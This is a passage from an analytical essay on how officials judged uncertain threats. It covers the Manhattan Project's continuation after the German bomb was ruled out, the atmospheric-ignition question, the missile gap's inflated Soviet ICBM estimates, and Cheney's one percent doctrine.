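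In April 1945 an Alsos team found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore near Stassfurt, in central Germany. Groves told Marshall that this seemed to "remove definitely any possibility" of a German atomic bomb in that war. He may have decided the previous December that a German bomb was very unlikely, but waited until April to rule it out. The December judgment was enough for deciding whether to continue the American program.

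### Why the work went on

By the time Alsos entered Germany in February 1945, it was also trying to keep German scientists and materials away from the Soviet Union. On March 15, American bombers dropped almost 2,000 tons of explosives on a uranium plant north of Berlin, because the plant lay in the planned Soviet zone and American troops could not reach it first.

In March 1944 General Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house in Los Alamos, where Rotblat was living. Rotblat wrote in *Rotblat Account*, first published in 1985, that Groves called subduing the Soviets the real purpose of the bomb. He admitted that he might not have the exact words, and in a 1989 interview he remembered Groves calling it only one of the bomb's purposes. The second version is much less startling, since a general could easily see a use for the bomb after the war and still be building it because of Germany.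 Wellerstein finds the remark plausible but a little "too perfect". Both versions are Rotblat's recollections, some forty years later, of what one man said at dinner.

IEER's *Always the Target* describes fragmentary records of a meeting on May 5, 1943, at which the project's senior committee already assumed that it would use the first bomb against Japanese forces. One reason recorded in the minutes was that the Germans would be more likely to learn something from a bomb that failed to explode, so the choice of Japan partly reflected respect for German physics. American intelligence did not expect a Japanese atomic bomb because, according to Houghton, it believed that Japan had too little raw material, too little industry and too few qualified physicists. Once Germany was out of the race, the bomb was therefore a weapon for defeating a country that could not retaliate with one, rather than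 insurance against a rival's bomb.

The evidence also arrived when the project was already far along. Its workforce had peaked at about 125,000 in the middle of 1944, and the first of its three big plutonium reactors started up in late September, two months before the Strasbourg papers were found. Popp and colleagues think the program by then had so much momentum that stopping was out of the question. The money already spent was a bad reason to continue, but it meant that finishing the bomb would cost much less than starting from nothing, and a bomb might shorten the war with Japan. Officials could have made a respectable case for continuing, but it seems that nobody required them to.

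Most of the scientists carried on too. Rotblat's colleagues most often told him that they were curious whether their calculations would prove correct. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped once Germany was no longer a danger, but feared that taking a stand would hurt their careers. Rotblat thought that even these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. The CERN Courier also describes it as remarkable that so few people in the laboratory questioned whether to continue.

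Rotblat had begun to doubt the German threat soon after he reached Los Alamos, because he could see how much effort the bomb demanded even from the United States. He stayed because he thought the Germans might have found a shortcut. In October 1944, by his account, Chadwick told him that intelligence reports indicated Germany was not working on a bomb, and he asked to leave. Sherwin was surprised by the date, which is a month before the evidence from Strasbourg, but Rotblat was sure. Security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to take the secrets to the Soviets. He showed that much of it was invented, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

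Rotblat's departure probably had more than one cause, though people often describe him as the one scientist who left on grounds of conscience. Andrew Brown, his biographer, argues that he was partly pushed out. Rotblat was still a Polish citizen, and a quarrel with the Americans over French scientists had given Chadwick a reason to remove anyone who was not British from his team. Rotblat himself wrote that his account omitted personal matters that were not unimportant. His stated reason may still be true, but these other factors make his departure weaker evidence of what a person would do on learning the facts about Germany.

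Rotblat's silence about why he left may have mattered more than his departure. The head of security at Los Alamos forbade him to tell anyone the reason, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. Norris adds that Groves tried to limit the news about Germany to keep the scientists working. Many of them had joined because of the German threat, and some could not reconsider because they did not know that the estimate of that threat had changed.

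### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The American program carried a catastrophic risk of its own, at least in theory. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a fission bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread around the world. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who was overseeing much of the research. Hans Bethe, who knew more about fusion than almost anyone, soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations and later said he "didn't believe it from the first minute", as Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports.

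The question was whether hot air would produce energy faster than it lost it. Fusion would add energy, but hot electrons would give off radiation that escaped through the surrounding air and cooled the reaction. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared the two rates in a secret 1946 report. Where they had no measurements, they chose the most dangerous assumption, such as that every collision between nitrogen nuclei would cause a reaction. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. At the worst point, where the air was far hotter than any bomb then planned could make it, the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. Even so, the three physicists thought further work highly desirable because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

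Most people know the story from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. Compton told her it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, a remark that Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also quotes. According to Buck, he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, but the calculations put it slightly lower.

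The figure of three in a million is doubtful. Calculations like those in the 1946 report give a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, not odds. If the physics was right, the atmosphere could not catch fire, and the remaining danger was that the physicists had overlooked something. It is hard to see how anyone could have arrived at three in a million for the chance of such an oversight. Perhaps Compton was only describing the largest risk he would have accepted, and Buck mistook it for a calculated result.

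About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1942, so a limit of three in a million on the chance of killing everyone allows an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives. A bomb that prevented a Nazi victory might easily have been worth that, if one counts only people alive at the time. The expected loss is vastly larger if one also counts everyone who would otherwise have been born later.

The scientists took seriously the risk that their bomb would ignite the atmosphere. One of them raised it, Oppenheimer took it to a senior colleague, and a skeptic with the right expertise checked the calculation. Their review had weaknesses. According to Physics Today, nobody had measured the relevant reaction rates before the first test, so nobody could strictly call ignition impossible. The fullest report came a year after that test, and everyone who judged the danger worked for the project. Still, they examined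 a remote danger from their own bomb much more closely than one would expect from people applying a double standard.

Compton had weighed the risk that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere and end the world against the risk of a Nazi victory. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the test on July 16, 1945, so the scientists then had less reason to accept even a tiny risk. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with Japan in Germany's place. In this case that did no harm, because the atmosphere was never in danger.

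The same omission was more serious for the program as a whole. By December 1944 Germany had almost no chance of building a bomb first, so the American program needed a different justification. Ending the war with Japan may have been a good enough one, but officials adopted it gradually and never reconsidered whether the project should continue.

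## The missile gap: estimates of what was possible read as forecasts

Between 1957 and 1961 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, perhaps enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. They called this the missile gap. The analysts who predicted it had better grounds for alarm than the physicists who feared a German bomb, because the Soviet program was real and had tested an ICBM before the United States did. But they did not know how many missiles the Soviets were deploying, and their main forecast for the middle of 1961 was at least 35 times too high.

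The Soviet Union announced an ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4. In November a committee appointed by President Eisenhower gave him a secret study, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, usually called the Gaither Report after chairman Rowan Gaither. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Eisenhower had wanted a second opinion on early warning and protecting civilians. The committee also worried that a surprise attack could catch the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) on their airfields. The report's conclusions soon reached the press, and Democrats used them against Eisenhower.

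The committee could not have known how little evidence there was for a large Soviet force. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection on the missile gap, reprints a chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that the estimates "virtually appeared out of thin air".

### The estimates year by year

The highest early figures are in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program*, a special estimate from December 1957. The intelligence agencies expected the first ten Soviet ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought the Soviet Union could probably have 100 about a year after that, and 500 within two or three years. The next estimate, from August 1958, moved the first ten missiles to 1959 but kept the same rate of growth (Office of the Historian, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*).

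US intelligence agencies first forecast a probable Soviet missile force in February 1960, in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (Office of the Historian). By August they could no longer agree on a forecast, and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list what each agency had expected. The missile gap scare ended in September 1961 with the estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961).

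| Soviet ICBMs | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957, possible | 100 at the latest | | 500 at the latest | |
| August 1958, possible | 100 during 1960 | | 500 during 1962 at the latest | |
| February 1960, majority | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | | 150 | | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | | 200 | | 700 |
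| August 1960, Army and Navy | | 50 | | 200 |
| June 1961, majority | | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| September 1961, majority | | 10–25 (September) | | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| **Soviet launchers, as analysts later counted them** | **4** | **4** | **38** | **91** |
| **US Atlas missiles, as planned in 1958** | **24 in 1960** | **65 in 1961** | | |

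The first two rows count missiles, and the other Soviet rows count launchers ready to fire. The later count comes from a history by two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird also reprint. The Arms Control Association gives an even lower figure of two Soviet ICBMs deployed at the end of 1960.

Every agency's estimate in August 1960 was too high, including that of the Army and Navy, whose figure for mid-1961 was still twelve times the actual number. After the September 1961 revision, the majority's range for mid-1963 included the actual number, while the Air Force's forecast was nearly three times as high as it should have been.

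The American row shows planned numbers, which Kaplan takes from a 1958 letter by Senator Stuart Symington, a leading critic of Eisenhower's defense policy. The first American ICBM was ready in September 1959, and the first Soviet one went on duty in January 1960. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap. The American Prospect (1994) gives 185 American ICBMs for the fall of 1961, but this is nearly three times the number in the 1958 plan and may well be too high.

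### Where the figure of four comes from

The September 1961 estimate gave a range of 10 to 25 Soviet ICBM launchers. At the low end, the Soviet Union could fire only a token salvo from its test range and one other complex, perhaps Plesetsk in northern Russia. The high end allowed for a few more complexes that nobody had found. Some accounts wrongly give the estimate as four missiles, including The American Prospect, which describes it as showing only four ICBMs, all at Plesetsk.

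A later official estimate, from October 1963, in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), recorded that the Soviet Union had deployed its first ICBM, the SS-6, on only four launchers at one complex. In a 1968 review included in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the Soviet estimates, thought that even the earlier estimate of 10 to 25 had been "somewhat high".

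The figure is also well known from the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation, a research institute sponsored by the Air Force. He told The Real News Network that in September 1961 someone at the Pentagon broke secrecy rules to tell him that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs. He may have heard exactly that, perhaps from someone counting only the launchers analysts had located. But his memory of the details is unreliable. He said satellites had already fully covered the possible sites, while the September estimate claimed good coverage of only a little more than half of the most likely areas.

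The number shocked Ellsberg because RAND had worked with much higher ones. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending National Intelligence Estimates to contractors, so RAND depended on the Air Force for its figures. Its analysts tested their conclusions against attacks by 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500 and thought this more than reasonable. Kaplan says that almost none of them knew of the Army and Navy dissents. Ellsberg remembers that his colleagues did know but thought the two services were keeping the estimate low to limit the Air Force's budget, and he remembers hearing some of them call this treason.

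Ellsberg concluded that the presence of only four missiles virtually disproved the idea that the Soviet Union was bent on world conquest. That seems too strong, because the September estimate also put the number of Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe. But having only four missiles was good evidence that Soviet leaders had not hurried to build a force that could disarm the United States.

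### How the estimates went wrong

The mistake began with a lack of evidence. For most of the 1950s, the CIA had no well-placed agents in the Soviet missile program. Its U-2 spy planes had photographed the test ranges but not most of the places where missiles might be deployed, and Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. On May 1, 1960, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 that was due to photograph Plesetsk, ending the flights over the Soviet Union.

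Analysts then had to decide how to interpret their failure to find any missile bases. Stoertz reports that they refused to treat the lack of firm evidence of deployment as evidence that there was none. This was fair while they had seen little of the country, but it became harder to defend as the searches went on. In the spring of 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected launch sites, many of them from a list that the Air Force had been slow to share, and could confirm only the test range. Roland Inlow, a senior CIA missile analyst, also worked out that deploying 500 missiles on the predicted schedule would take hundreds of thousands of workers, perhaps half a million, who would be hard to hide along with everything they needed.

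In footnotes to the August 1960 estimate, since published by the Office of the Historian, Army intelligence objected that much of the direct evidence was negative and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The majority preferred to supplement what they saw as insufficient evidence with arguments about Soviet strategy.

Some of those arguments started from what Soviet industry could produce. Air Force analysts measured factory floors in photographs, assumed that the factories used the space efficiently and got faster with practice, and calculated how many missiles they could build. According to Kaplan, the Air Force took its total of 500 missiles from an earlier forecast of Soviet bombers that had turned out to be wrong. The bomber figure had matched the number of aircraft that American planners thought the Soviet Union would need to attack the United States.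 Analysts assumed an aim, worked out the force it required, and then treated signs of such a force as confirmation of the aim. Kaufmann lists this kind of circular reasoning as a sign of threat inflation.

A footnote in the August 1958 estimate explains that the figures of 100 and 500 missiles were chosen "arbitrarily", to give some measure of Soviet capacity, and did not represent probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles. People read them as a forecast anyway, and the December 1957 estimate helps explain why. It defined a "substantial" capability as 500 missiles, and its first conclusion was that the Soviet Union would seek a substantial capability as rapidly as possible, so a reader who put the two together would expect 500 missiles.

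Critics then compared this possible future force with the missiles that the United States had already built or firmly scheduled. In 1959 Neil McElroy, the Secretary of Defense, testified that the Soviet Union could soon have a three-to-one advantage in missiles. The estimates did not make this comparison, since they did not cover American forces, and they were much less certain than an American production schedule. Counting only ICBMs also left out the bombers, which carried most of the American striking power. TIME's *What About the Missile Gap?* reported the Eisenhower administration's answer that a gap in missiles would not mean a gap in the power to retaliate.

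The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made all this worse by bluffing. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs, and he liked to say that its factories turned them out like sausages. He told his son that the actual number of missiles mattered less than Americans' belief in Soviet power. In June 1959 CIA analysts accepted his claim of mass production as fact. They had some reason to trust it, since the December 1957 estimate had noted that Soviet announcements about missiles usually had some basis, but this one had very little. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the great ICBM program was a hoax.

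In August 1960 the first successful mission of Corona, a secret American satellite program, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Another mission photographed Plesetsk in December. By the summer of 1961 the satellite photographs had shown that many suspected sites were empty and that complexes for newer missiles were still under construction. The analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome SS-6s and wait for a better missile.

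The Air Force was still not persuaded. Its intelligence chief argued in September 1961 that the SS-6 had been ready early and had performed well, so the Soviet Union must have deployed a substantial number. Even after the photographs had come in, he was still inferring what a rival had done from what it could do.

### From possible to probable

Thomas Gates, who had succeeded McElroy as Secretary of Defense, tried to correct the misreading in January 1960. He told a House committee that earlier figures had dealt with "theoretical Soviet capability" and that he now had, for the first time, an estimate of what the Soviet Union would probably do. He also denied that there was a missile gap.

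Gates was right to make the distinction, but it also suited the administration, which was resisting calls for more spending, and Senate Democrats were suspicious. Lyndon Johnson chaired a hearing eleven days before the new estimate became final and asked why the "yardstick" for measuring the threat had changed. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, replied that the agency had learned more about the Soviet program and was not relying only on a new yardstick.

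Dulles had a reasonable case. In August 1959 a panel of outside missile experts had found that the Soviet Union had tested only about 15 ICBMs since the panel last met, rather than the 20 to 30 the panel had expected. The panel concluded that the program was moving at a deliberate pace and was not a crash effort. Most of the intelligence agencies came to agree.

But the new method did little to correct the numbers. Analysts estimated that the Soviets would probably have 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961, when they actually had four. Reading estimates of a possible force as forecasts therefore explains only the first part of the missile gap. By 1960 the analysts were making real forecasts, which were wrong because they had misjudged what Soviet leaders wanted. They assumed that anyone with a working ICBM would quickly build enough to threaten American bomber bases.

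Some officials also wanted to bring back estimates of what was possible. In June 1961 the State Department's intelligence director asked in a footnote for the estimate to include the largest force the Soviet Union could have, as well as the probable one. The request was sensible, because officials planning defenses need to know both the worst that could happen and how likely it is.

### Who gained from high figures

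The Air Force had the most to gain from high estimates, because a large Soviet missile force would mean more targets to hit and more losses to allow for, and both were reasons to build more American bombers and missiles. Its estimates were usually the highest, and SAC's were higher still. Kaplan describes SAC intelligence officers who gave briefings on Soviet ICBMs hidden in barns and medieval monasteries. Ellsberg heard that in August 1961 SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, believed the Soviets already had 1,000 ICBMs.

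Contractors had an interest too. Thomas Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the Atlas missile, and had once been an assistant to Senator Symington. In August 1958 he went with Symington to see Dulles and complained that the CIA had reported only six Soviet ICBM tests. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready. Lanphier reasoned that if the Soviet Union was about to deploy 100 missiles, it must have carried out many more than six tests. Dulles had a committee look into it, which found nothing to support Lanphier's claim. Lanphier's sources may have counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

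Lanphier was right, though, that six tests did not fit with a forecast of 100 missiles and that one of the two numbers had to be wrong. He chose to doubt the test count, the conclusion that favored his employer. Over the next several months, Dulles and his staff reluctantly decided that the forecast was wrong.

Symington, Johnson and John F. Kennedy, Democrats who hoped to be president, all made missiles an issue and attacked Eisenhower over them. Their information came mostly from the Air Force. According to Kaplan, nobody in the Senate knew how widely the agencies disagreed, and Eisenhower would not tell Symington about the U-2.

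It is a mistake to judge an estimate only by who gains from it. The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, but many people dismissed their estimates because low figures helped them compete with the Air Force for money. There was also reason to doubt the Navy's judgment, since its head of intelligence had spent years refusing to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb.

### What Kennedy had been told

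Kennedy made the gap a theme of his 1960 campaign. In October he said on television that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Dulles had briefed him at home on July 23 for more than two hours, and Soviet missiles and bombers were among the subjects. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, uses a letter by Dulles to refute the common excuse that Kennedy had not seen the secret evidence.

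But the briefing probably did not show Kennedy that he was mistaken. The estimate in force that day still predicted 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. The most important comparison, between American and Soviet missile forces, was outside the CIA's job. If Dulles passed on the current estimate, a careful listener could still have believed there was a gap, though perhaps a smaller one than the Air Force was describing.

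In February 1961 Kennedy's new Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, embarrassed him by telling reporters in a background briefing that he had found no sign of a gap. Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, describes the president as furious when he read the resulting headline in bed. McNamara was right, but the intelligence agencies did not formally cut their forecast until June.

### The case for the estimators

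The analysts had a fair amount of evidence. By January 1960 they had detected 21 successful Soviet ICBM flights, 15 of them in the previous year. The SS-6 was powerful and reliable, and later served for years as a space rocket. It was a poor weapon because its very cold fuel could not stay in the missile for long, but the tests did not reveal that Soviet leaders had decided to build so few. The analysts were also right about the number of medium-range missiles, and barely had to change that figure when the satellite pictures came in.

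The analysts were also open about how little they knew. In a briefing note drafted in February 1961, Sherman Kent called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but he wrote that the ICBM was too important to American security for the analysts to feel free to refuse.

The United States had good reason to worry about its bombers. About 100 ICBMs might have been enough to destroy almost all of SAC's bases, and the country depended heavily on those bases to deter an attack until it had missiles in protected silos and on submarines. Albert Wohlstetter of RAND argued in 1959 that deterrence depended on how much of the American force would survive a first strike, not on how many missiles each side had. Even a one-in-ten chance that the CIA's forecast was right would probably have justified spreading the bombers over more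 airfields.

This argument is persuasive, but it supports only some of what people asked for. A threat to bombers on the ground is a reason to protect them, whether the enemy has 50 missiles or 500, but a much weaker reason to build many more missiles. The Air Force accepted dispersing its bombers and keeping some in the air around the clock, measures that promised it more aircraft, but it resisted underground shelters for the bombers. Its officers said shelters would cost $10 billion or more. Kaplan thinks they really feared that sheltered bombers would weaken the case for the other measures.

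### What the United States built

After the first Soviet ICBM and Sputnik, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. They included several ICBMs, and the largest program became Minuteman, a solid-fuel missile in a hardened silo. The Navy was also building Polaris submarines, each carrying 16 missiles that would be very hard for an enemy to destroy.

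The missile gap doesn't explain all of this. The United States would have wanted ICBMs anyway, and missiles in silos and submarines were a good solution to the vulnerability of its bombers. The gap probably affected how many missiles the country bought, and how fast, more than whether it bought them.

The Kennedy administration did not cut the number of Minuteman missiles to match the September 1961 estimate. By Ellsberg's account, the Air Force had wanted as many as 10,000 and would not settle for fewer than 1,600. McNamara said that he could not really justify more than about 400, which would be enough to annihilate the Soviet Union, but that he would face impeachment if he went below 1,000, so he aimed for 1,000. Ellsberg adds that an economist advising Kennedy saw Minuteman spending as a way to stimulate the economy in a recession. All these figures come from Ellsberg, who opposed the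 build-up and was recalling them many years later. If they are right, McNamara refused much of what the Air Force asked for but still built about two and a half times as many missiles as he thought necessary.

He had one respectable reason not to cut further. Missiles take years to build, and the Soviet force was going to grow. In October 1963 the intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1969. Later in the decade they made the opposite mistake and forecast too few. But the 1963 estimate found no sign that Soviet leaders were trying to match the United States in numbers.

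As with the atomic bomb in December 1944, the rival turned out to be much weaker than expected, but the program it had helped to justify continued. Ellsberg cites Raymond Garthoff's account of an official group's discussions about what the new estimates meant. The group asked whether American forces were still adequate and concluded that they were. Garthoff pointed out that nobody asked whether there might be too many missiles. Answering that would have meant considering the risks of keeping so many ready to fire, including the chance of launching one by mistake.

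## The one percent doctrine: small chances treated as certainties

During the missile gap, American intelligence agencies argued for years about how many missiles the Soviet Union probably had. In November 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney suggested that probability should hardly affect how the government responded to one kind of threat. If there was even a 1 percent chance that al-Qaeda was getting help with a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as though it were certain. People came to call this the one percent doctrine.

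### What Cheney said

The scare began with two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudiri Abdul Majeed. They had founded UTN, an organization whose stated purpose was relief work in Afghanistan. *Pakistani Nuclear Scientists* (Albright and Higgins, 2002) reports that Mahmood had helped start Pakistan's uranium enrichment program and had designed a reactor that could make enough plutonium for two or three weapons a year. He also believed that sunspots had influenced the French Revolution and that genies might solve the energy crisis. In August 2001 the two men sat around a campfire in Afghanistan with Osama bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, and talked about how to build a nuclear bomb.

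*The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, an excerpt from the journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, describes how CIA director George Tenet briefed Cheney and national security adviser Condoleezza Rice on the news. Cheney called the danger a "low-probability, high-impact event". If there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, he said, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". In a passage that Suskind read aloud on PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney added that it was not about analysis or "finding a preponderance of evidence".

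Suskind did not attend the meeting, and the Columbia Journalism Review mocked the "corny recreated conversation" in his book. But Tenet, who did attend, confirms the gist in *At the Center of the Storm* (2007). He recalls that President Bush was there too, and that Cheney asked whether al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapon. A CIA analyst replied that it probably did not, but he couldn't assure Cheney of this. Cheney then said that if there was a 1 percent chance, "you have to pursue it as if it were true".

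The difference in wording matters because pursuing a lead as if it were true may only mean investigating it thoroughly, whereas treating it as certain in the response could mean going to war over it. Tenet thinks people have misinterpreted the remark, and is convinced that Cheney did not want officials to ignore contrary evidence or apply the same policy to every threat. Tenet was defending decisions he had helped to make, so his reading is not neutral either. Still, the claim that one remark became a general rule guiding American policy for years rests on Suskind's reporting.

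The immediate response was modest. Bush sent Tenet to Pakistan, where President Musharraf objected that men hiding in caves could not build a nuclear bomb. Tenet asked him to investigate UTN more vigorously and inventory Pakistan's nuclear material. Under questioning, Mahmood admitted he had given al-Qaeda a rough, hand-drawn bomb design. He had told bin Laden that the hardest part was getting fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium). Bin Laden asked what would happen if they already had it, and Mahmood could not tell whether the question was hypothetical.

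There was little reason to trust either Pakistan's reassurances or bin Laden's claims. A senior member of Pakistan's atomic energy commission put the chance that the two men had given nuclear arms to the Taliban, who then ruled Afghanistan, at "less than zero". But Albright and Higgins also cite an official who recalled orders in the mid-1990s to tell the Americans that Pakistan was not developing nuclear weapons, although it had already assembled some. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, bin Laden told a journalist on November 8, 2001 that he had nuclear weapons as a deterrent, then declined to say where he had got them.

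The campfire meeting was a good reason to take the danger more seriously. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who ran the CIA's work on terrorists and weapons of mass destruction (WMD), calls it his "galvanizing moment" in The Christian Science Monitor's *One man's quest to keep nukes away from Al Qaeda*. But later findings also supported the analyst's "probably not". The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 review requested by Bush, found that the agencies had correctly judged that al-Qaeda had limited ability to cause mass casualties with such weapons, although the war in Afghanistan revealed much about its research.

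### What a 1 percent chance can justify

On one reading, the doctrine is sensible. Even a small chance of a disaster is worth a lot of effort and money to avoid if the disaster would be bad enough. The mathematician John Allen Paulos (2006), in *Who's Counting*, points out that doctors routinely vaccinate people against diseases they have much less than a 1 percent chance of catching.

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 units and has a 1 percent chance of happening. The expected loss is 10 units, so a measure that would remove the danger completely is worth spending up to 10 on. Officials who treat the disaster as certain will be willing to spend up to 1,000, a hundred times as much. Tenet's trip to Islamabad cost so little compared with a nuclear explosion in New York that it was worthwhile under either approach. The two approaches lead to different decisions only when a response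 costs between 10 and 1,000.

Taking the doctrine literally also distorts comparisons between threats. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths deserves no less attention than a 50 percent chance of 200 deaths (quoted in a City Journal review). The expected loss is 100 deaths in both cases. Someone who treats both threats as certain will compare 10,000 deaths with 200 and give the first threat fifty times the weight.

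The doctrine also makes investigation look pointless. In the example above, suppose that removing the danger would cost 100 and finding out whether it was real would cost 1. Investigating first would cost 2 on average, because the government would pay 1 every time and another 100 only in the one case out of a hundred where the danger was real. Acting at once would cost 100 to avoid the same expected loss of 10. Paulos imagines a doctor who follows Cheney's rule and orders chemotherapy for a woman with a sore throat and fatigue, because there is at least a 1 percent chance of cancer and more tests would take too long.

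### Too many threats, and too little use for evidence

Many things have a 1 percent chance of being true. After September 11, Tenet asked friendly and unfriendly intelligence services around the world for threat information. According to an interview in Washington Monthly's *The CIA Since the Turn of the Century* (2026), the CIA's analysts knew that between 50 and 99 percent of it was worthless, but it went to the Oval Office unfiltered. Even if 99 percent was worthless, an average report had a 1 percent chance of being worth something, which would just about have met Cheney's threshold.

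If a hundred independent reports of planned attacks each have a 1 percent chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is about 63 percent, so a government would be foolish to ignore them all. But on average only one will be true, and a government that treats every report as certain will prepare for a hundred attacks. "Almost no chance" now officially means 1 to 5 percent, so if analysts reported almost no chance of an attack, officials who took the doctrine literally would have to respond as if the attack were certain.

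Some of the responses were modest. When foreign services passed on rumors of a small nuclear device on its way to New York, the Energy Department quietly sent radiation detectors, Tenet recalls. Others were harder to defend. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, reviewing Sunstein's book in the London Review of Books, retells Suskind's story about officials who suspected al-Qaeda of hiding the coordinates of targets in digital pictures. Soldiers flooded Grand Central Station at various times in 2003 as a result, but the theory turned out to have almost no basis.

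Waldron is more worried about the doctrine's effect on moral limits. Many opponents of torture make an exception for a prisoner who knows where a nuclear bomb is about to go off. Such cases hardly ever arise, because interrogators would need to know that the bomb existed and that the prisoner could lead them to it. Under the doctrine, they need only a 1 percent chance that this is true, so the exception permits them to torture real suspects.

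In Tenet's account, the analyst had already told Cheney that al-Qaeda probably did not have a weapon when Cheney stated his rule. Cheney's reply meant that only proof would be enough. Tenet denies that Cheney wanted to ignore contrary evidence, but he also writes that the government had to "rule out any possibility" of terrorists succeeding, which contrary evidence almost never does. The physicists who feared a German bomb had set a similar standard, but captured letters eventually provided something close to proof. It is hard to imagine any papers that could have shown that no terrorist anywhere would get a bomb.

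Later evidence is not much help either. In The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer's *Interview of the Vice President By Jim Lehrer* (2009), Cheney said the most important thing in the administration's record was that there had not been another mass attack. He may have been right to take some credit. But if a threat really has a 1 percent chance of coming true, nothing will happen 99 times out of 100 even if the government takes no action.

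### Applying the rule to the response

The doctrine leads to a contradiction when it is applied to the risk of acting as well as the risk from a rival. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a rival will cause a catastrophe, and a 1 percent chance that acting against the rival will cause one. Under the doctrine, both catastrophes count as certain, so the government must both act and not act.

Treating both catastrophes as certain and avoiding the larger can still lead to a bad decision, because it ignores how likely each one is. Suppose the rival has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000, while the response has a 50 percent chance of causing one with a loss of 900. A government that compares only 1,000 with 900 will respond, accepting an expected loss of 450 to avoid one of 10.

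A similar conflict arose before the invasion of Iraq. In October 2002, Tenet wrote in *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet* that Iraq appeared for now to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States. Tenet added that if Saddam Hussein concluded he could no longer deter an American-led attack, he would probably become much less constrained, and might even help Islamist terrorists carry out a WMD attack as his "last chance to exact vengeance". The letter gave no odds, but "might" is hard to read as less than 1 percent. Anyone who applied the doctrine evenly would have had to treat it as certain that Saddam would help terrorists both if he stayed in power and if the United States invaded.

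In practice, an official can follow the doctrine only by applying it to the dangers a rival poses and not to the dangers of the response, which is a double standard. Strict versions of the precautionary principle fail in the same way. Phillips-Robins shows this with the example of research on new pathogens, which might help stop the next pandemic or start it.

### Climate change

Soon after Suskind's book came out, Sunstein remarked that Cheney seemed to be endorsing the precautionary principle, which environmentalists had long invoked. Al Gore, the previous vice president, could be understood as making the same argument about climate change, though he thought the chance of disaster was well over 1 percent. Cayman Compass' *Going Cheney on climate*, a newspaper column that quotes this, complains that many people who defended Cheney's rule for nuclear terrorism said not to worry at all about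 catastrophic warming. The philosopher Chris Bertram (2008) makes the same complaint in *The one per cent doctrine*, arguing that even the most determined skeptic must think there is more than a 1 percent chance that people are warming the planet.

The column, though, treats a 1 percent chance of an irreversible catastrophe as a reason to buy insurance rather than as a certainty, which is the sensible reading of the doctrine. A government that treated the worst climate forecasts as certain would have to do almost anything to keep them from coming true.

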